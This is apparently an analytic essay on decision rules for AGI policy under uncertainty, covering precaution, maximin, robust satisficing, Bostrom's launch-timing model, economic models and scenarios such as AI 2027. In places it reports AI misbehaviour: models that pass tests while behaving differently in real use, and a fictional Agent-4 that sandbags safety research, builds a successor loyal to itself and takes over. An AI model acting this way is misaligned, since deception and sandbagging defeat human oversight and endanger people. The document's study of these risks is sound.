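Laws and treaties on dangerous technologies often use a decision rule stated in words, the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) distinguishes weak versions from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein calls this a truism, but a useful one against people who demand proof of harm before acting. A strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or nature, even if the evidence is slight and the regulation is expensive.

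Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In each case the principle forbids both the risky activity and the rule against it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks.

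AGI policy fits this pattern closely. Adopting no new policy risks a takeover, pacing might let a less careful rival get ahead, and a halt might prevent new medicines that would have saved lives. If any outcome of 30 or less in the table counts as serious harm, all four policies are forbidden. If the threshold is 10 or less, only the halt is permitted, but that result assumes that losing AGI's benefits is not a serious harm.

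The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when it applies. As Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains, Gardiner took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth. Choosers should follow maximin if

1. they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes,
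2. they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees,
3. the other options could have outcomes that they can hardly accept, and
4. the threats are realistic.

Gardiner gave the example of a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would gladly give up the chance of an extra $50.

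The first and third conditions are plausible for AGI. The fourth is disputed, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI. The second fails in the table, where the halt guarantees 30 and the alternatives offer up to 100. Bostrom would not consider that difference small, because he thinks superintelligence might let people live for 1,400 years.

Someone content with life as it is might give the halt a score of 65 instead of 30, which would bring the second condition closer to being met. The halt would then win under equal probabilities, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, as well as maximin. Sunstein raises this as an objection to Gardiner, since people hardly need a special principle to justify avoiding a possible catastrophe when they can do so by giving up almost nothing. Real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. Sunstein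 mentions AI in particular, where removing the worst case would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

The requirement that threats be realistic can by itself determine which policy maximin picks. Suppose there were a fourth state in which enforcing a halt starts a war between nuclear powers, so that the halt scores 0 and the slowdown scores at least 10. Maximin would then pick the slowdown. Whether a halt is the cautious choice depends on whether the analyst considers such a war realistic enough to include, which is the kind of judgment about probability that the rule was supposed to avoid. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that precaution comes down to one principle, and compares precaution to the varied safety practices used in navigation.

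Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people have probabilities to work with. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the chooser would lose by avoiding it. In the table, choosing the halt over the slowdown gains 20 points if safety is very hard and loses 40 in each of the other two states, so it is a poor choice unless the very hard state is quite likely. Someone who feels that the step from 10 to 30 is the difference between extinction and survival, and so matters more than any gain above 30, should change the scores before changing the rule.

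*Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but accepts it in some conditions, including when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In that situation, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may justify avoiding them anyway. None of these objections defeats a weak precautionary principle. Sunstein would match the response to the strength of the evidence, with research when evidence of a danger is weak, disclosure when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still. For AI, this would favor incident reports and outside evaluations now, and limits on development if they reveal signs of danger.

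### Good enough in most futures

Lempert and colleagues at RAND take a different approach to deep uncertainty, preferring robust options to ones that are best in a single future. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the decision rule behind this advice, which they call robust satisficing. Satisficing means accepting something good enough without insisting on the best.

In one early application, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two as ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They built a computer model of the economy and chose 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the much larger number of plausible ones. They looked for a policy whose regret stayed low across these cases. Adding subsidies to the tax could be worthwhile if, for example, people learned about new technologies by using them.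 The method was meant to find the conditions under which each policy does well, so that officials could debate those conditions.

Under robust satisficing, the decision-maker sets a threshold for an acceptable outcome and picks the option that meets it in the most futures. The results for three states follow.

| Acceptable means at least | No new policy | Pacing | Verified slowdown | Indefinite halt | Choice |
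|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Halt |
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Pacing or slowdown (tie) |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Slowdown |
| 95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No new policy |

A world without AGI scores 30, so the halt is acceptable in every state and wins outright if the threshold is 25, but is acceptable in none and comes last if the threshold is 40. Choosing between these thresholds means deciding whether a world without AGI is good enough. People who think it is will find the halt very robust. Bostrom will not, because to him such a world means that everyone now alive dies of aging or something else. The word "robust" can obscure this disagreement because it sounds like a technical property of a policy.

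Lempert and colleagues usually define "acceptable" by regret. If a regret of 25 or less is acceptable, pacing passes in all three states, the slowdown in two, and the other two options in one each, so pacing wins. But if the "no new policy" option is removed, the slowdown also passes in all three states and ties with pacing. Defining "acceptable" by regret therefore has the same fault that Chernoff found in minimax regret, that removing one option can change how the others rank.

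Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler in an election. If 60 percent of voters want some combination of taxes and subsidies and 40 percent want only a tax, the combination wins. But if there are two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax wins with 40 percent. Under approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, the two versions would not take votes from each other. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, with futures in place of voters and an option counted as approved in each future where it does well enough. It avoids spoilers as long as the threshold for doing well enough does not depend on which other options are on the list.

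A fixed threshold also fits catastrophes better than regret does. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a runaway greenhouse effect would still be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. The same is true of a misaligned takeover. If every policy led to a takeover, each would have a regret of zero, and all of them would be acceptable by the regret standard.

Two difficulties remain even with a fixed threshold. First, counting futures gives each one the same weight, which looks much like treating them as equally likely, an objection Mogensen and Thorstad find hard to answer. Advocates of robustness distrust single probabilities, but they may be using one without saying so. Second, the rule can rate a policy and an improved version of it equally. If a better design raised pacing's scores to 92, 47 and 7, both versions would still pass in two states at a threshold of 40. The obvious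 remedy is to use the threshold only to make a shortlist, then drop any option that another one beats in every state.

There is also little evidence that robust satisficing leads to better decisions in practice. It is used mainly for long-term policy, where results take decades. For now, its appeal rests mostly on the intuition that it is unwise to bet everything on a best guess when the chosen policy would be disastrous if another reasonable guess were right.

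### What could justify one rule over another

Given Milnor's result, anyone arguing for a rule has to say which reasonable condition it gives up and why that is tolerable in the case at hand. For AGI, one consideration is where the desire for caution comes from, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two sources. The first is ambiguity aversion, where people who cannot assign sharp probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable. The second is risk avoidance, where people give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know the probabilities.

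These two attitudes respond differently to better forecasts. Suppose everyone agreed that safety has a 50 percent chance of being easy, a 25 percent chance of being hard, and a 25 percent chance of being very hard. Someone who favored a halt only because of ambiguity would then switch to pacing, which has the highest expected value at 57.5.

A risk-avoidant person might still choose something more cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a way of calculating this. The chooser starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, after multiplying the step by a reduced version of the chance of getting at least that far. If the reduced version is the square of the chance, then

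pacing = 5 + 0.75² × 40 + 0.5² × 45 ≈ 39

verified slowdown = 10 + 0.75² × 60 ≈ 44.

Adopting no new policy gets about 28 and the halt stays at 30, so the slowdown wins. If the fourth power replaced the square, the halt would win. Caution comes in degrees, with maximin at the extreme, and a moderate amount of it supports a moderate policy.

The decision rules of the 1950s assume that the chooser knows nothing about how likely each state is, but people have seen how current AI models behave and how often safety methods fail. Ignoring this evidence to apply maximin or equal probabilities is hard to defend if even a rough estimate would place p on one side of a threshold. These rules are easier to defend when honest estimates of p spread across several thresholds, so that expected value doesn't favor a single policy.

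Who bears the risk also matters when choosing a rule. An investor may put a large weight on the best case because only their own money is at risk, but a government that did the same would be gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. The Hurwicz rule favors having no new policy only if the best case gets more than a third of the weight. The lack of consent also counts against extreme pessimism, since patients who need a cure have not agreed to give it up so that others can avoid a possible disaster. Officials who answer to both groups have some reason to prefer minimax regret or a moderate form of risk avoidance, because no group then ends up extremely far from what another policy would have given it in the same state.

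Almost any policy wins under some decision rule, so these considerations won't settle the matter for someone who already knows which policy they want. A good test of sincerity is whether people accept the same rule on other issues. A legislator who wants to halt AI because of the worst case should be willing to judge research on dangerous viruses by its worst case too. Similarly, if a legislator wants to leave AI alone because of the best case, they should be willing to judge a new drug by the millions of people it might cure, even if it might poison them instead.

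## Waiting, irreversibility and the timing of AGI

The decision rules of the 1950s treat a policy as a one-time choice. But governments can choose again next year, when they may know more, and this can be a reason to wait. Waiting can mean delaying regulation until there is better evidence of danger, or delaying AGI until it is safer. These are opposite policies, so a good argument for one may count against the other.

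### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop wilderness that nobody can restore afterward. They showed that comparing "develop now" with "never develop" leaves out option value, the extra worth of a choice that people can still change after they learn more.

Suppose a government is thinking of damming a valley. The dam would earn $2 million this year and $20 million in later years. There is a 50 percent chance that the valley contains a rare species whose loss would cost $36 million, and a survey will settle the matter within a year. The expected values are

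build now = 2 + 20 − 0.5 × 36 = $4 million

wait, then build only if the species is absent = 0.5 × 20 = $10 million.

Building now is better than never building, but waiting is better still. If the government had to commit today to building next year whatever the survey found, it could expect only 20 − 18 = $2 million. The freedom to respond to the survey is therefore worth $8 million, far more than the $2 million it gives up by waiting.

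Without the survey, waiting would cost $2 million and provide no information. Waiting is also less attractive if someone else might build first. Suppose a neighboring state might dam the valley during the year and keep the revenue. If it did, the government would earn nothing and have an even chance of losing the species, an expected loss of $18 million. If q is the probability that the neighbor builds, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 18 × q million dollars, which is more than $4 million only when q is below about 21 percent. A company has the same problem when it decides whether to hold back an AI system while its rivals continue with theirs.

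Option value favors delaying AGI because some mistakes with AGI would be permanent. Nobody could recall a model once its files were on thousands of computers, or reverse a takeover by a misaligned AI. But regulation can be hard to undo too. American regulators controlled airfares for about 40 years before Congress deregulated them in 1978, and a worldwide body set up to enforce a halt might last as long. Delay also has permanent effects, since some people would die waiting for a cure and a country that gives up its lead may not regain it.

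Everyone can therefore appeal to option value, so it is more useful to compare how hard each mistake would be to reverse. Forty years of expensive flights were a real but recoverable loss. A permanent ban closes off far more options than a reporting rule that expires in three years. Carlsmith's advice to "build the brakes" amounts to buying an option, since a government pays now for the ability to slow AI later and may never use it.

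### Waiting for evidence

The case for delaying regulation is that early rules often address the wrong problem. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the motor car's most serious drawback was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to cities and the air, whole economies depended on them. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easy to control while it is young, when nobody knows which controls it needs, and hard to control once the need is obvious. He recommended choosing technologies and policies whose faults people can find quickly and correct cheaply.

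In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts describe a faster version of this problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about their dangers accumulates slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Cars took decades to spread, whereas an AI model can reach millions of users before anyone has studied it properly. Waiting may not bring clearer evidence, because models are getting better at telling tests from real use, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will still pass it.

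People can also demand evidence as a way to stall. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985 called for more evidence to play down the urgency of action and protect their profits. These cases show that a high standard of proof favors whoever would lose from regulation, especially if they also hold most of the data, but not that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is acting in bad faith.

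Casper and colleagues conclude that a government that wants evidence-based AI policy should first make rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States all have substantial room to do more. A government that postpones limits on AI will know more next year if it requires incident reports in the meantime. Otherwise, it may face the same choice with little new evidence.

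Incident reports are useful for dangers that begin with small accidents, such as cyberattacks by poorly controlled agents, but less useful if the first clear sign of a danger is the catastrophe itself. Much of the disagreement about when to regulate comes from different expectations about warning signs. Someone who expects them can reasonably favor delaying strict rules, but not someone who expects a capable system to hide its faults until it is too late.

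### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom has made the most detailed attempt to work out how long to delay AGI itself. He starts from the surgery comparison and the simple choice between launching now and never launching, then adds the option of delaying.

The 97 percent threshold in the simple choice is one result of Bostrom's general formula. Let m₀ be the share of people who die each year without AGI and m₁ the share who die each year after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if the risk x satisfies

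x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400, so the threshold is 97.1 percent if the quality of life stays the same. If life became twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 percent. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, with quality unchanged, the threshold would fall to 33.3 percent. The 97.1 percent figure therefore depends mostly on how long people would live after a success.

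A patient may also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom models this by letting safety research cut the risk by a constant percentage each year. Delay lowers the risk, but in the meantime 2.5 percent of people die each year of other causes. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r measures the speed of safety progress. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall that far, so 9.4 years is the best delay. The table gives the results for several starting risks and rates of progress.

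| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk is below | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, delays are longest when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. A short delay is enough if research is fast, but if it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that people would do better to launch AGI at a risk of up to 69 percent. Amodei's case for an extra year or two therefore fits the model only if safety research is fast enough.

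Discounting future years also changes the best time to launch. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. But discounting can also favor an earlier launch if AGI would make life much better as well as longer, because people would want the improvement sooner.

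Bostrom next lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help them. In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months and 25 percent in the following year. This roughly halves the risk in 16 months, which would take more than 12 years at 5 percent a year. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best pause after reaching it is about nine months. For someone who could also speed up the earlier stage, the best policy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip the five years and then pause for about 16 months.

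That advice conflicts with pacing today, and the conflict comes from a factual question about how closely current models resemble AGI. Amodei thinks they are already similar enough to be worth studying. If he is right, the productive period may have begun. If AGI will need quite different methods, much of the extra safety work done now may not carry over. Bostrom's plan also requires a developer to stop just when its system has become most valuable, and he admits that strong competition makes this harder.

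In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and developers test it repeatedly while making it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Tests shorten the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one scenario. In a second scenario, they lengthen it from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. People are better off on average in both, for the same reason that the survey helps in the valley. The tests don't help if the developer has already decided to launch.

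A badly run pause could do more harm than good. Bostrom worries, for example, about a pause that exempts national security, which would move research into military programs with less outside oversight. A treaty might drive work into secret laboratories or provoke conflict when countries accuse each other of cheating. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to pause, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban has no such end, so he thinks it more likely to become permanent.

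### Testing the model's assumptions

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this disclaimer is not enough, since a powerful executive could still read Bostrom's paper as permission to rush. He also objects that most people want humanity to continue as well as more healthy years for themselves, while Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only people who already exist. Häggström expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000.

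Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One reader of Bostrom's post on the forum LessWrong recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for a purely self-interested person is 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 percent, and would still expect to live 1,008 years. That is a small sacrifice for people who care about future generations, though those who don't care at all may reject it.

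Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses surgery for themselves, whereas a company that launches superintelligence chooses for eight billion people. He would require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of them. Bostrom has replied to another critic that a patient may want to know the odds no matter who makes the final decision. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it leaves open whether a company may act on the result.

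The model also sets the near-term death rate too high. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, it assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, starting now. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or only 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so the model makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are. If m₀ is 0.75 percent, research that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year should continue until the risk is about 6 percent, rather than 19 percent. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay rises from 8 months to roughly a decade, even if only existing people count.

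The assumption that AGI brings great life extension affects the timing as much as the threshold. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year would justify waiting almost 11 years. The benefits might also go to few people. If one person in ten lived 1,400 years and everybody else gained nothing, average life expectancy would still be 176 years. A calculation based on that average would accept a risk of up to 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit.

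The launch of AGI may be gradual. Bostrom acknowledges this but expects the main tradeoffs to stay the same. In a gradual launch, developers could notice trouble and stop partway, which makes the early steps less dangerous. Weaker AI might also produce some of the medical advances first, so waiting longer for the rest would do less harm. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where AGI is available immediately and has a 50 percent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years under ordinary death rates and 6.3 years if medicine has already cut deaths to the level he expects from AGI.

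### What the economic models add

Economists have studied similar choices with money as well as years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it before stopping for good. Another year is worth the risk if a 10 percent gain in consumption outweighs a 1 percent chance of losing everything, which it does as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is now worth 6 times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

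How long Jones's society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the society runs the AI for 40 years. Survivors end up 55 times as rich, but there is a one in three chance that everyone dies first. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, the society stops after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. People are then only about 60 percent richer, but more wealth is not worth the risk. Economists cannot measure this rate precisely, and studying AI models will not reveal it.

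Jones's result changes again if AI also helps people live longer. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra decade of good health is still valuable, so people should accept far more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. Bostrom's thresholds are so high for the same reason. Anyone who expects AGI to bring mostly cheaper goods and services should want much more caution than someone who expects it to cure aging.

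Jones later concluded, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on making AI safer could be justified even if future generations were given no weight. American officials value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. The result depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk. It supports action that doesn't slow AI, so a person could accept Jones's case for running the AI and still reject doing nothing.

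*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster. Industries adopt it one after another, and some that do will be unable to stop using it. Society gradually learns whether the danger is real. In the model, the best course is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence in the technology's safety grows. If the damage would be large and in proportion to the technology's power, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm in the industries that could not abandon it. Companies left to themselves would adopt too fast, since they do not bear all the harm.

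In that model, people learn as time passes, whether or not they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans changed this assumption in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if society can then withdraw the technology. This reasoning applies to biased hiring software, since an employer can study its mistakes and switch it off, but not to an AI takeover, which people could not correct after learning from it. It may therefore make sense to hurry the release of ordinary AI products and delay systems that might escape control.

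None of these models includes a rival decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two states racing to AGI, each of which can spend longer on safety only by increasing the chance that the other moves first. Each state has a reason to hurry, even though launching with no safety research almost guarantees misaligned AGI. Both states could therefore prefer a long delay and still fail to get one.

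The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes the rival indirectly, as a limit on delay. Gan distinguishes the danger of each month a powerful model is in use from the danger of each step up to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months at each level without removing any steps, so it makes people safer only if they use the time for safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) goes further, arguing that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the period in which people can destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

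Gan tests whether a regulator might promise both to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at nearly all intellectual work, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without further safety research, the last model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The 12-month limit on delays allows 30 months in total, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

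In the policy that Gan examines most closely, a company does safety research first and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can keep up its original pace with one eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety. One version of this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The benefit looks large relative to the loss, but it depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is much less productive than assumed, the regulator will have to break one of its promises.

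### How much delay the proposals would bring

Most of the delays in these models are far longer than anything companies or lawmakers are seriously considering. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of three measures: Amodei's proposed legal waiting period before a new AI model may help with AI research, the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, and a six-week delay in training an AI model.

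| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the lost time is recovered because researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. The real delay from the longer waiting period could be shorter than estimated, because the estimate assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities.

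A waiting period does not add its full length to the development time of every model, because companies can keep using older models for research in the meantime. It therefore sets a country back less in a race than it may appear to. But the AI Futures Project puts the leading country only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could still use up most of that lead if the rival did not slow down as well.

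Even a two-month delay in launching AGI can be worthwhile. About 10 million people die in two months, a little over 0.1 percent of the world's population. If launching AGI carried a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and a successful launch would prevent these deaths, the delay would only have to lower that risk to about 19.9 percent to save more lives than were lost by waiting. Companies would probably achieve this if they put serious effort into safety research during the delay, but they might not if they only waited.

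Lifland supports the waiting period but doubts that an extra year or two would be enough. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and, if the talks failed, resume as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and Lifland's impression is that he considers this possible without much international cooperation. Domestic pacing may be enough if the safety work takes a year or two, but ten years of work would require an international agreement.

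## Scenario analysis as a test of policies

The timing models leave out most of how companies and governments would act toward one another during a slowdown, and these interactions may cause a slowdown to fail. A scenario can include them because it is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go. People write AI scenarios to explore a range of futures, to forecast the most likely one, or to test whether a recommended policy could succeed. A scenario written for one purpose can be poor evidence for another, so it helps to know how its writers built it and what they assumed.

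### Exploring a range of futures

In July 2025, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations published *The future of AI*, which contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI that does AI research brings rapid progress, and in whether one actor dominates development or many compete.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were fairly independent of each other. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded sets it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant,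 grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these after hearing from 20 experts outside the AI industry. It decided not to say how likely each story was.

The team dropped some sets of answers because they were contradictory. For example, an American company cannot be a year ahead of everyone else if the United States is less than a year ahead of China. It dropped others for practical reasons, including futures in which powerful models that anyone can download cause no large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible but less useful to policymakers, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Anyone who judged the danger of such models by counting scenarios would therefore overestimate it. The missing futures are also ones in which leaving those models alone would have worked well.

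None of the five scenarios is labeled as inaction, but "Plateau" comes close, with governments mostly leaving AI models alone until 2028. In 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In the first ending, the new model is only slightly better, investors flee, and by 2029 AI is cheap, useful and widely available. In the second, the gamble succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Outsiders then remove its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm retailers and town governments. The United States, the European Union and China hurriedly ban publication of the largest models.

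Governments behave the same way in both endings until the training run finishes. An assumption about the technology determines whether the result is good or bad, so "Plateau" cannot show whether inaction is wise. It can show officials what to watch for, and it suggests that a government that adds no policy now may add a hasty one after a crisis.

### Forecasting the likeliest future

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) aimed for accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, whose team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year for AGI, but their median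 dates ranged from 2028 to 2035, so they thought AGI would probably come later than in the story.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. By September 2027, it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, which make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A Chinese company that stole an earlier model is two months behind. Agent-4 has come to prioritize knowledge and influence over following OpenBrain's instructions, and it holds back on safety research that might expose this. OpenBrain's safety team finds warning signs but no proof.

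The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

Of the two endings, the race ending is closer to no new policy, but the government still intervenes. It tightens chip controls, places officials inside OpenBrain's project, and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centers. It also prepares to take computers from OpenBrain's American rivals if the country's lead is in danger. None of these measures limits how fast OpenBrain may develop AI. The ending therefore describes a race that the government assists, which could be more dangerous than one it stays out of.

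The writers also chose to make Agent-4 misaligned, which is the main cause of the disaster. The AI Futures Project says there is no consensus on what goals early AGI would have, and that it picked "a specific hypothesis" to keep the story concrete. If Agent-4 had shared OpenBrain's goals, the same decision to race could have led to a dangerous concentration of power without an AI takeover. The race ending shows how a misaligned system might take over while its makers hesitate, but it includes no estimate of how often racing would produce such a system.

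Comparing the two endings doesn't measure the benefit of slowing down either. The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then wrote a second to show a more hopeful outcome. It found the second harder to write because the story had to get from a bad situation to a good result. In early 2026 the team tried different assumptions in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In this scenario, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and events take a different course once OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned.

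A dated forecast is useful because people can check it. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before answering. This record is a good reason to take the team's views on technology seriously. It is weaker support for the team's views on policy, because none of those successes required predicting how outcomes would differ between policies.

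### Describing a recommended future

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 to recommend a policy it calls Plan A. The group tries to predict what would follow if governments adopted Plan A, though it does not expect them to.

In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI would have fully automated AI research. All research on improving AI becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and lets governments see whether anyone is breaking the rules. Each side can also destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

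Besides Plan A, *AI 2040* has branches for four other plans, including an indefinite halt. Together these cover the main ways the United States could respond or fail to respond. Before the story begins, the forecasters say they are pessimistic about a continued race, a view that goes back to *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* therefore assumes that inaction ends badly, and a reader who doubts this will find the case for Plan A much weaker.

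The forecasters also treat governments unequally. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the story assumes that America makes good choices throughout while everyone else follows their incentives. This is partly fair, since evaluating an option means asking what would happen if somebody chose it. But Plan A requires good choices from 2029 to 2040, which is three presidential terms. A more even comparison would include a version of Plan A in which one president loses interest or cheats, and a version of no new policy in which the companies behave unusually well.

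### Scenario scrutiny

The reasoning behind *AI 2040* comes from AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay that proposes a test for any plan. The plan's supporters try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it improves the world. At each step they ask what happens next and whether anyone in the story could gain by acting differently. If they get stuck, they have found a weak point in the plan.

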